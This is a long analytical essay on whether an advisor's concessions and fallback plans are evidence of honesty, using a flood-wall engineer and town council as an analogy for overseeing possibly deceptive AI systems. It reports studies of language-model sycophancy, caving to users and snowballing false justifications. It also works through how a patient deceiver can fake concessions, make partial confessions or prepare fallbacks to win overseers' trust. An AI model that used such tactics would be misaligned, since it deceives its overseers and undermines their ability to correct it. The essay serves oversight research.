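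In one study, researchers tested two recent OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions that the models had answered correctly. The researchers added a claim in favour of a wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed experts, reference works and software tools far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

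Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases, which counts against the idea that a model works out what its reader wants to hear.

But it doesn't show that approval played no part in training. A learned habit of agreeing could persist when nobody is there to reward it. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

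The dispute matters for honesty because a model that gives a councillor's claim too much weight is mistaken but sincere, while one that agrees to please is insincere. The private-grader result supports the first explanation, at least for factual multiple-choice questions. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work.

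This account also predicts that a model that caves less will learn less from good corrections, and the results matched. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Instructing the models not to defer to the user reduced both caving and learning from good corrections. An overseer who chose an advisor purely for its firmness might therefore get one that ignores evidence as well as pressure.

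Research on models' internal workings supports the same conclusion. In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights (individual parameters) that contributed most to caving. The models then caved less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights again, using only examples of models following outside sources, about a third were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples of caving gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so caving and following outside sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

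Aamir and Bin Adil looked for signs of caving in a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each step. They compared the activity before the model caved with the activity before it held firm on the same question, and took the average difference as a "direction" for caving. In models below 7 billion parameters, this direction predicted caving too weakly to pass a threshold they had set in advance. In Qwen2.5-7B it passed easily, and removing it lowered the cave rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it barely passed, and removing it made no detectable difference. A single direction therefore explains only about a quarter of the caving in one model, and does not control sycophancy by itself.

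Lee pushed Qwen3-4B's internal activity towards holding firm. When the model had to answer without reasoning, this eliminated caving, but the correction rate also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Some evidence suggests that reasoning separates caving from correction. A detector that Lee trained only on corrections helped to predict caving when replies were short, but did not help when they were long.

### Attachment to an earlier answer

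Models can also hold on to a claim for reasons that have little to do with evidence. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text it has already written. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made further false claims to justify it. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT could recognise 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. Such false justifications can arise simply because the model is continuing its own text, even though they resemble the lies a deceiver tells to support an earlier one.

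Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how one unsupported claim affects the next in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable, but that depends on the measure. After a supported claim, the chance that the next was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, but its chance of making one rises more after a previous mistake.

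Some of this pattern could arise because hard parts of a subject produce several errors in a row. To limit this effect, Chakrabarti also compared claims within answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained.

Models also miss errors in their own text that they would catch in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors into either the user's message or the model's own reply, then checked whether the model reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in recovery, so a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models, none trained to reason at length, was 64.5%.

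The effect was much smaller for mistakes the models had made themselves. When Tsui took errors the models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the remaining cases, the model may not have known enough to spot the error.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary training conversations rarely show speakers correcting themselves, while the examples used to train reasoning models are full of words such as "wait" and "but". Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. An overseer who sees a model fail to correct its own mistake should therefore hesitate to call it concealment, especially if the model wasn't prompted to check its work.

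Language models also state more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with one of its four possible answers, presented as either the model's or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. This included wrong answers that the models had never chosen. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made its stated confidence more accurate, and an overseer can do this without access to the model's internals.

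In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separately measured models' tendencies to keep their answers too firmly and to change them too easily. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then gave them advice attributed to another model, along with how often that model was supposedly right. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could choose its advice. In half the conditions the tested model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

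In the main results, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it added no new information about the city. Simple copying doesn't explain the result. In a separate test that asked for the even number in a pair, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, and the model usually changed it.

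When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as probability theory justifies. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would leave it about 36% confident, and it would switch. Agreeing advice affected the model's confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

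Whether Gemma gave way depended on two errors with opposite effects, neither related to honesty. When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. An overseer could more than double the number of concessions just by leaving the first answer out of the conversation.

A model's confidence after an argument is also a poor guide. *CRAwDAD*, a 2025 study of debates between two models about cause and effect, found that models that defended their answers against criticism were no less confident afterward. Models were also more likely to change their answer when the opponent expressed more confidence, either because confident critics argued better or because the models reacted to the confidence figure itself. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated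 confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. "I'm 95% sure the soil is firm" may mostly indicate that the advisor will stand by the claim.

### Training models to resist and to accept

Developers who see a model cave may want to train it to stand its ground. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed why that can backfire and offered an alternative, persuasion-balanced training. It generates its own examples:

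1. Two small models answer a trivia question separately, so that they often disagree.
2. They discuss it for up to four turns. At each turn, the researchers generate several alternative replies. Some argue by logic, emotion or claimed expertise, and others accept or resist the previous argument.
3. A reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus the points of every reply that follows from it.
4. When two alternative replies to the same message give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the example to imitate and the other the example to avoid.

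Some of these pairs reward the model for keeping a right answer, and others for giving up a wrong one. The first kind is more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two. For comparison, they trained other models on only one kind of pair. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three runs.

| Training | When a wrong answer challenges a right one | When a right answer challenges a wrong one | Overall | Before and after "Are you sure?" |
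|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 73.1% → 40.1% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 65.2% → 55.7% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 43.9% → 43.5% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 73.2% → 73.4% |

Resist-only training nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction. It also failed to protect right answers in this model, though it protected them in two smaller models. Yet the model lost just 0.4 points on the "Are you sure?" test. A developer who looked only at that drop would think the training had worked, even though in some runs the model had started refusing to answer.

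One-sided training overcorrects because it never requires the model to judge an argument. The model can fit every example by never changing its answer if they all keep the existing one, or by always agreeing if they all accept the other speaker's answer. When the training data includes both kinds of example, neither habit fits all of them, and the model has to find something that distinguishes good corrections from bad ones.

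Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the balanced training would switch answers, using the probabilities the model assigned to its current answer and to the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference.

Balanced training also made a change of answer more informative. Before the training, the 70-billion-parameter model ended up with the right answer in 61.5% of cases when the challenger was right, and abandoned the right answer in 45.5% of cases when the challenger was wrong. After the training, the figures were 68.7% and 19.6%. If we count both outcomes as giving way, the model went from being about 1.4 times as likely to give way when the challenger was right as when the challenger was wrong to about 3.5 times as likely.

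The training helped when the critic, like the council, knew less than the advisor. The researchers paired a 70-billion-parameter model with a weaker 8-billion-parameter one and let them discuss trivia questions. Without the training, average accuracy after the discussion was about 75% if the weaker model answered first and 69% if the stronger one did. The model that answered first also faced the other's objection first, so the weaker model was talking the stronger one out of right answers. Balanced training reduced the gap to about two points.

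The experiments used trivia and common-sense questions, where a critic can name the right answer, but a councillor with doubts about the soil usually can't name one. A model that switches to whichever answer it rates more probable will also tend to reject a true correction that it rates as unlikely, however honest it is about what it believes.

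## Can a deceiver fake a concession?

A deceiver can say "you're right, the soil is too soft" as easily as an honest engineer can. Once the council starts to trust engineers who say such things, a deceiver has a reason to say them too. How often deceivers concede depends on how much they lose by conceding and how much they gain from the council's trust.

### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed speaker and a listener who then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want different outcomes, the speaker can convey only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer their interests are, the more the listener can learn.

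Suppose the right height for a flood wall is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres, and only the engineer knows it. The engineer always wants the wall to be one metre higher than the town needs, and the council knows this. If the council believed the engineer's exact figure, the engineer would add a metre. If the council then subtracted a metre, the engineer would add two.

The most the engineer can credibly say is whether the right height is below or above three metres. The council then builds to the middle of the stated range, which is 1.5 metres for "below" and 6.5 for "above". If the right height is exactly three metres, the engineer wants four and gets a wall that is 2.5 metres off either way. The engineer does better by saying "below" if the right height is under three metres and "above" if it is over, so the statement is believable. This assumes that the engineer's loss,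 like the council's, grows with the square of the error. If the engineer wanted only 20 centimetres extra, there could be up to five believable ranges. If the engineer wanted 2.5 metres extra, nothing the engineer said about the height would be believable.

*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, covers the extreme case in which the speaker gains whatever the listener loses. The listener then does no better than if the speaker had babbled. The notes compare babbling to pooling, in which honest and dishonest advisors behave alike.

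An engineer gives up nothing by saying "You're right" if the plan can stay as it was. In Lee's experiment, a model apologised in most of its replies but usually kept its answer. But a deceiver who wants the wall does give something up by making a concession that cancels it.

### What a signal has to cost

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a costly action can reveal what kind of person is taking it. In its main example, the action is getting an education, which doesn't make anyone more productive. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive ones are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much.

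Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying, so they do better to take the wage of 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, which is better than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's belief about education turns out to be correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work. If studying cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from their education.

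A concession works as a signal only if it hurts deceivers more than honest advisors. In the earlier example, backing down left the deceiver 40 worse off and the honest engineer 10 better off. The two behave differently as long as the reward for conceding is worth less than 40 to the deceiver. But the reward is the council's trust, and the council gives more of it when concessions seem to be good evidence. Spence described a similar loop, in which employers set wages based on their beliefs, wages affect who studies, and the results change employers' beliefs.

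Suppose honest engineers always say what they think, so they concede to the 80% of valid criticisms that they recognise as valid. Deceivers concede if the extra trust is worth more to them than the 40 they lose by conceding. When few deceivers concede, a concession earns a lot of trust, so more of them start to concede. Each concession then earns less trust, and the share of deceivers who concede stops rising when the extra trust is worth exactly 40.

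Let *V* be the value to a deceiver of being fully trusted rather than fully distrusted, and let *d* be the share of valid criticisms that deceivers concede. If the council's trust starts at 50%, it becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + *d*) after a concession and 0.2 / (1.2 − *d*) after a refusal. The balance is where *V* times the difference between these two trust levels equals 40.

| Value of full trust to the deceiver (*V*) | Valid criticisms to which deceivers concede | Likelihood ratio for a concession | Probability of honesty after a concession |
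|---|---|---|---|
| 48 or less | 0% | No upper limit | 100% |
| 80 | 31% | 2.6 | 72% |
| 200 | 64% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 400 | 73% | 1.10 | 52% |

If deceivers lose nothing by conceding, they concede more and more often until they match honest engineers, who concede to 80% of valid criticisms. The ratio is then 0.80 / 0.80 = 1, and the probability of honesty stays at 50% whether the engineer concedes or not. If deceivers conceded to 90%, holding firm would be evidence of honesty, with a ratio of 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.

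So the objection is right about concessions that a deceiver loses nothing by making, and partly right about the rest. If a deceiver would lose something by conceding, the concession is still some evidence of honesty, but it becomes weaker evidence as trust becomes more valuable. This is a problem for a council choosing an engineer for the next twenty years, because a deceiver would give up a lot to be trusted for that long.

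### How much trust an admission earns

People reward concessions, so deceivers have a reason to fake them. John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, studied 84 founders of new companies who pitched to investors in a competition. Twenty changed their position when the investors challenged it. The paper's totals and its odds ratio of 5.87 imply that 11 of those 20 reached the final, compared with 11 of the 64 who didn't back down. The founders who changed their position were therefore about three times as likely to advance (the paper's figure of almost six times is the ratio of the odds). This could be partly because founders with better businesses found it easier to give way.

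In a follow-up experiment, 311 people read about a founder who had left labour costs out of a profit forecast. A moderator pointed out the mistake, and correcting it would lower the forecast by 5%. On a seven-point scale, readers' support for letting the founder advance averaged 4.95 if he corrected the figure and 3.45 if he insisted he was right. They also rated the founder who backed down as more intelligent (5.13 against 3.97) but less confident (4.50 against 5.65).

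How people judge a concession also depends on the job. When 186 people chose between a candidate who had backed down in a debate and one who hadn't, 73% preferred the one who backed down as an engineer, but only 49% did as a motivational speaker. All these debates and forecasts were about facts. On matters of opinion, people thought better of the person who held firm.

In 2023, the blog Data Colada presented evidence of data tampering in four other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the co-authors. Those papers have since been retracted, and Gino sued the bloggers. Their evidence didn't concern this paper, but the paper's results would be more convincing if another team replicated them.

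John and colleagues measured whether backing down makes someone look competent, which is different from looking honest. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer measured both in *No harm in being self-corrective* (2021). In their first experiment, 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist, who either said he now doubted one of his studies because it had weaknesses or said the study had none. He then said whether he would adopt reforms such as sharing his data. Readers rated his integrity and benevolence together on a six-point scale.

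| What the psychologist said about reforms | Rating if he said his study had no weaknesses | Rating if he criticised his study |
|---|---|---|
| He won't adopt any | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| He will adopt some | 4.65 | 4.95 |
| He will adopt many | 4.84 | 5.06 |

Self-criticism raised the rating by about 0.3. A promise to adopt some reforms raised it by more than 1.1, and promising many made no significant further difference. The psychologist could therefore get nearly all the benefit from a small promise that nobody in the experiment would check.

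Self-criticism had no significant effect on how expert the researcher seemed or on how credible readers expected his future research to be. Altenmüller and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a science blogger who admitted an error seemed more honest and well-meaning but less expert. An engineer who admitted an error to the council would have to decide whether it cares more about honesty or skill.

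Some of these benefits reflect a penalty for refusing to admit anything. In a second experiment, Altenmüller and colleagues found that the difference came mostly from the psychologist who denied that his study had any weaknesses. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, in which 317 people read an article about a fictional doctor's research into long COVID. In one version, a colleague said the doctor was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In another, the colleague said the doctor was not afraid to assert what she knows, and a third version had no such cues.

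Readers' trust averaged 6.43 for the humble doctor, 6.17 for the doctor in the plain article and 5.62 for the assertive one. The difference between the humble doctor and the one in the plain article wasn't statistically significant. In the next experiment, with a psychologist who studied political disagreement, humility did raise trust significantly above the plain article, but assertiveness again lowered it by more. A deceiver may therefore get much of the benefit just by not sounding arrogant.

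People who persuade for a living use admissions to gain trust. Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Advertisers may mention a small drawback to make their praise of a product more believable.

Apart from the founders, the people in these experiments were fictional, so readers' trust in them couldn't be right or wrong. The experiments show that a few well-chosen sentences can win trust, and a deceiver can write them too.

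Few of the founders conceded, even though conceding seems to help. John and colleagues found that people correctly predict that backing down will make them look more intelligent, and that they are more willing to do it in relative privacy. They conclude that people hold out to save face. Embarrassment can keep both honest advisors and deceivers from conceding, so it doesn't help the council tell them apart. A deceiver who doesn't mind embarrassment can earn trust that an honest but proud engineer misses out on.

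### Confessing to part of it

A deceiver can admit to part of a deception and hide the rest. In *I cheated, but only a little*, Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014) let people cheat for money by overstating how many coin tosses they had predicted correctly, then gave them a chance to confess. Many of those who confessed admitted to only part of their cheating, especially those who had cheated as much as they could. For example, someone who predicted five tosses correctly but claimed ten might confess that the real number was eight, which still overstates it by three.

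The cheaters expected a partial confession to be more believable than no confession, and it was. This is a problem for any overseer who treats an admission as a sign that the rest of the story is true. If the biggest cheats are especially likely to make partial confessions, a small admission gives little assurance that nothing worse is hidden.

People who confessed partially felt worse than those who confessed fully or not at all. But they hadn't expected to, so the prospect of feeling worse couldn't have deterred them.

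The engineer whose family owns the east bank could do the same. If a councillor asks about conflicts of interest, the engineer might mention a cousin's small field near the river and leave out the parents' much larger one. Because the admission is true and slightly embarrassing, the councillors may think they have heard everything. They would do better to look up every plot in the land registry, as they would have done if the engineer had denied having any conflict.

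### Concessions that a deceiver would rather avoid

The hardest deceiver to catch is a patient one, who concedes small points so that he will be believed on a large one. Spence noted that people who expect to return to a market may report accurately now so that others believe them later. He left such people out of his model, but an engineer who advises the same council for twenty years is in that position.

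Suppose that one deceiver in ten is patient, and concedes to valid criticisms as often as an honest engineer does until the decision that matters comes up. The other nine concede to 30%. After *n* concessions to separate valid criticisms, the likelihood ratio is

0.8ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ).

If the council starts out 50% confident that the advisor is honest, its confidence rises to 70% after one concession and 90% after five, but never passes 91%. Without patient deceivers, five concessions would have raised it to over 99%. More concessions of the same kind soon stop helping, because by then the only deceivers left are the patient ones, who make them too, so the council has to consider what the advisor gives up with each concession.

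#### Giving up the disputed action

A deceiver who withdraws the plan for the wall loses the land sale, so this is the most direct way to make a concession a real sacrifice. It works only if the deceiver wants the wall, and the council doesn't know whether that is so. A patient deceiver will withdraw ten plans for drains and footbridges to keep the one for the wall.

Even giving up the wall can profit the engineer. If it costs the engineer 40 and the engineer hopes to win a later contract worth 400, the engineer gains on average if the extra trust raises the chance of winning that contract by more than ten percentage points. The engineer also loses little by withdrawing the plan if it can be brought back next year, or if a second proposal that serves the same purpose is ready. The council should at least check that the engineer has withdrawn the wall itself, and hasn't just accepted that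 the soil is soft and recommended the same wall on deeper foundations.

The council can also ask for something that only a deceiver would mind giving up, such as a signed contract that bars the engineer's relatives from selling land to the project. An honest engineer with no land nearby loses nothing by signing, while a deceiver loses the whole sale. This meets Spence's condition almost perfectly, but only for motives the council has thought of. Such a contract is much harder to write for an AI system whose aim nobody has identified.

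#### Revealing something new

An admission can give the council information it didn't have, such as the old drain under the site. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of cases between cheap talk, where people can lie freely, and disclosure, where people can withhold information but not lie about it, because others can verify it. The admission about the drain is near the disclosure end because the council can dig for the drain, while "I did have some private doubts about the site" is near cheap talk.

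An admission is more reliable if it can be checked, but that doesn't mean it harms the adviser's case. A patient deceiver can reveal ten true, checkable facts about the drainage without weakening the case for the wall. An admission is stronger evidence of honesty if it damages the plan the engineer was defending, for example if the engineer volunteers that a relative owns most of the east bank.

The council can also draw conclusions from silence. If it knows that the engineer has a soil survey but won't show it, it can assume the results are bad. Engineers with good results then have a reason to show them, which makes silence look worse, until even those with mediocre results do better to show them. But this doesn't work if the council doesn't know a survey exists, and a patient deceiver will make sure it hears only about the harmless ones.

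#### Having to change other claims

If the soil is soft, the foundations cost more, the work takes longer and the wall may no longer be the cheapest option. An engineer who accepts the objection but changes none of those figures either hasn't thought it through or is only agreeing in words. The council can ask the engineer what else changes and compare the answer with the original report.

A careful deceiver will also change the figures, as far as the plan allows. Suppose the east wall costs 6 million and the west wall 7 million. An honest estimate for the extra foundations on the east bank might be 2 million, which makes the west bank cheaper. The deceiver accepts that the soil is soft, estimates the foundations at 0.8 million, and still recommends the east bank at 6.8 million. The recommendation now matches the figures, and the engineer seems to have been open about the extra cost.

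This concession is valuable because it turns a broad judgment into a figure that someone else can check. The council can ask a builder what the foundations would cost without saying why it wants to know. A patient deceiver would rather concede an isolated point, such as the colour of the railings, that leaves nothing further to check.

### When the concession is false but the wall is gone

If the council wants to avoid building a wall that will fail, it may not matter much why the engineer withdrew the plan. In the table above, when the value of full trust to deceivers rose from 80 to 400, the likelihood ratio fell from 2.6 to 1.10, so the council learned much less about who was honest. But deceivers also withdrew 73 of every 100 harmful plans that met a valid criticism, up from 31, which prevented more bad walls.

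The reply is strongest when the council can't judge the objection for itself, because then the engineer's concession may be the only thing that stops it from building the wall. If the council knows that the soil is too soft, it can reject the plan whatever the engineer says.

A deceiver's concession can do more harm than good if it leads the council to trust the engineer more on matters nobody has checked. Suppose withdrawing the wall saves the town 10 million. The council doesn't realise that deceivers have learned to concede as often as honest engineers, so its trust rises from 50% to 73%, as in the original example. The engineer next proposes a reservoir that would harm the town by 50 million, and the chance that the council accepts it unchecked equals its trust in the engineer. The extra 23 percentage points of trust then add 11.5 million to the expected harm, which is more than the 10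 million the concession saved.

The council could act on the concession but still check the reservoir as carefully as before. But if engineers know that conceding never earns them trust, a deceiver who loses 40 by withdrawing the wall will go back to defending it. Rewarding concessions with trust therefore gets more bad plans withdrawn, but it also makes a concession weaker evidence of honesty.

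## What does offering a fallback alternative show?

A fallback alternative is a second recommendation that an advisor offers when the overseer rejects the first. If the council turns down the east wall, for example, someone will ask the engineer what to build instead. An engineer who wants the town to stay dry can probably name another way to do it, while one who wants to sell the family's land may have nothing else to suggest. A good fallback might therefore be evidence of honesty. But a deceiver can prepare one in advance, and an honest engineer may offer a poor one because they fear a second refusal.

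### Why a deceiver may have no second choice

This argument assumes that several good options exist. If only a wall on the east bank would hold the river back, an honest engineer would have no fallback to offer either. The argument also assumes that the engineer knows the other options, and someone who has only designed walls may not. Finally, it assumes that few of the options can serve the hidden aim. A deceiver who profits from any large concrete structure could offer many fallbacks.

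An invented example shows how much the last assumption matters. Suppose there are four other ways to protect the town, all equally likely to be the next best, and an honest engineer names the one that is. 85% of the time, a deceiver names an option that pays the family, and otherwise gives up the sale to look honest. The council starts out 50% confident that the engineer is honest.

| Options, out of four, that also pay the family | Probability of honesty if the fallback pays the family | Probability of honesty if it doesn't |
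|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 83% |
| Two | 37% | 77% |
| Three | 47% | 63% |

The council can use these figures only if it knows which options pay the family, which means it already suspects the motive. If it doesn't know, it can compare the engineer's two recommendations and look for something they share that the other options lack, such as a landowner or a supplier. The shared feature may be innocent, since the two best plans probably have some of the same strengths.

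The council learns more by asking about alternatives before it decides on the wall. While the wall is still under discussion, a deceiver who cares only about the wall does better to say that nothing else would work. Once the council has ruled it out for good, the same deceiver loses nothing by naming the best remaining option, and may gain some trust by doing so.

### Asking for too much first

A deceiver may want the fallback all along. An engineer hoping for a three-metre wall can propose a five-metre one, let the council refuse, and then appear to settle for three. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, tested it on 72 students at Arizona State University. When an assistant asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, about 17% agreed.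 Other students were first asked to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention centre for two years. After they refused, 50% agreed to the zoo trip.

Cialdini and colleagues attributed this to reciprocity, since the person asking seems to have made a concession and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany and got similar compliance rates, which they reported in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021). They approached 410 people on a campus in Cologne, according to Genschow's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

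The usual effect is much smaller than in those two experiments. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found that using the technique had a correlation of 0.14 with people agreeing to a request, across 89 comparisons, and 0.08 with their doing what was asked, across 53. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a 2001 meta-analysis that put the odds ratio at 1.46, which would raise compliance from 17% to about 23%. Jordan also tried the technique on language models. It made some model families more compliant and others less, so replacing the councillors with an AI overseer wouldn't reliably solve the problem.

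Offering a fallback is weaker evidence of honesty if some deceivers plan their retreat in advance. Suppose 80% of honest engineers have a fallback ready, compared with 40% of deceivers who didn't plan to retreat. If no deceivers planned it, the likelihood ratio is 2. If half of them did, and so always have a fallback, the deceivers' overall rate rises to 70% and the ratio falls to 1.14. If more than two thirds did, having a fallback ready would count against the engineer's honesty.

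The research that Jordan reviews also suggests some defences. The technique backfires when the first request is outrageous, and it works best when the same person makes both requests in one conversation with no delay. The council could therefore leave the second proposal until its next meeting, or give it to a committee that never heard the first. Most of this research concerns favours for good causes, so these defences may work less well against professional advice. The deceiver also takes some risk, because negotiators who detected the technique trusted the other side less in two experiments reported in *Think twice before using door-in-the-face tactics in repeated negotiation* (Wong and Howard, 2018).

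### Recommending what the council will accept

An engineer with no land at stake and no hidden aim may still recommend the wrong fallback. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an advisor who agrees with the client about which project is better but gains nothing if the client rejects them all. The client knows this, so the advisor has no hidden aim.

In their numerical example, adapted to the council, a wall is worth either 1 or 7 to the town, and dredging the river is worth either 4 or 6. All four combinations are equally likely, and only the engineer knows the true values. The council can also keep its money, which is worth, say, 5.2.

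Suppose the engineer always recommended the better project. The engineer would recommend the wall only when it was worth 7, so the council would accept. The engineer would recommend dredging whenever the wall was worth 1, and dredging would then be worth 5 on average. The council would refuse, since 5 is less than 5.2.

Now suppose the wall is worth 1 and dredging is worth 4. An engineer who truthfully recommends dredging gets a refusal, which is worth nothing to the engineer. Recommending the wall at least gets something built. Both sides adjust to this temptation until neither can do better:

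1. When the wall is worth 1 and dredging 4, the engineer recommends the wall a third of the time.
2. The engineer now recommends dredging less often when it is worth only 4, so its average value when recommended rises to 5.2.
3. The council is then indifferent between dredging and keeping its money, and it accepts dredging a quarter of the time.
4. A quarter of 4 is 1, which is what the engineer gets from the wall, so the engineer is indifferent too.

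Che and colleagues call this pandering. Pandering favours the project that looks better when an honest advisor recommends it. Here that is the wall, even though dredging is worth more on average (5 against 4). The council gets 5.75 on average. It would get 6 if it let the engineer choose between the projects and gave up its right to refuse.

The model has only one round, but the same pressure should apply to fallbacks. After the council rejects a recommendation, the engineer knows more about what it will accept and has fewer chances left to get anything built. The second proposal may therefore reflect the council's preferences more than the engineer's judgment.

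Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, found strong pandering among 80 students playing consultants and clients. The consultant knew which of two projects was good and earned $8 if the client chose either one over an outside option. When the two projects were equally attractive to the client, consultants recommended the wrong one about 10% of the time. When project A would pay the client $10 if good and project B only $5, consultants recommended A in 62% of the cases where B was the good one, and made the opposite false recommendation only 3% of the time.

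Suspicion also distorted the advice. In another version, the client knew that some consultants earned a higher commission on A, but not whether their own consultant did. When A was the good project, consultants who earned no extra commission on it still recommended B 51% of the time, because recommending A would have looked self-interested. An honest engineer whom the council suspects of favouring the east bank has the same reason to propose a west bank option, even if the east bank has a better one. So a fallback that goes against the suspected motive may be decent evidence that the engineer doesn't have that motive, but poor evidence that the fallback is the best option available.

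### What the fallback keeps from the first plan

Once a councillor has shown that the east bank is soft clay, a fallback that still depends on firm soil there shows that the engineer hasn't accepted the objection. The council should also check whether the fallback still puts a heavy structure on the clay, since that feature drew the objection. The same wall on deeper foundations would do so, even though it wouldn't depend on firm soil.

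If the engineer ranked the fallback before hearing the councillors' objection, the engineer can't have designed it to suit that objection. But an honest engineer may think of a better idea during the meeting, so a new fallback doesn't prove bad faith.

The engineer should also be able to say what the town loses by taking the fallback. If the fallback is just as good as the first plan, the council can reasonably ask why the engineer didn't mention it earlier. A deceiver who wants the fallback has a reason to understate the loss, and one who still hopes to revive the first plan has a reason to exaggerate it. For example, saying the west wall would cost 9 million when it would really cost 7 million makes the east wall look more attractive again.

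Three possible fallbacks show how these checks work, and where they fail.

| Fallback | Depends on firm soil | Puts a wall on the clay | Ranked before the objection | States the loss correctly | Buys the family's land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower wall on the east bank | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wall on the west bank | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Storage basin on the east bank | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

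The lower wall is the first plan with less concrete, but the west wall is a real alternative. It stands on gravel and on land the town already owns, and the engineer listed it second in a letter sent before the meeting. The engineer says it would cost a million more than the original estimate for the east wall and leave some allotments unprotected. A builder and a flood map confirm both points. If this engineer had a hidden interest in the east bank, recommending the west wall would mean giving up that interest.

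The storage basin, a large hollow that fills when the river rises, does just as well on the first four checks. Clay is even an advantage, because it holds water. The engineer ranked the basin second in advance and is open about its cost. But a basin takes up more land than a wall, so the family would sell more of its fields. The engineer wanted to sell land, and either plan would do that.

The first four checks show whether the engineer took the objection seriously, but a deceiver can sincerely do that when the objection doesn't threaten the hidden aim. To detect a hidden aim behind the basin, the council has to ask who gains from it. The council can look that up in the land registry when the advisor is an engineer, but no such register exists for an AI system's aims.

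### Asking for a ranked list first

The council could ask the engineer to rank several options and explain the ranking before anyone criticises the first. The engineer then can't tailor the second choice to the objection or later claim that no alternative exists. The council can also see how close the options are in the engineer's view. If the engineer rates the first two almost equally but then defends the first strongly, the council can ask why.

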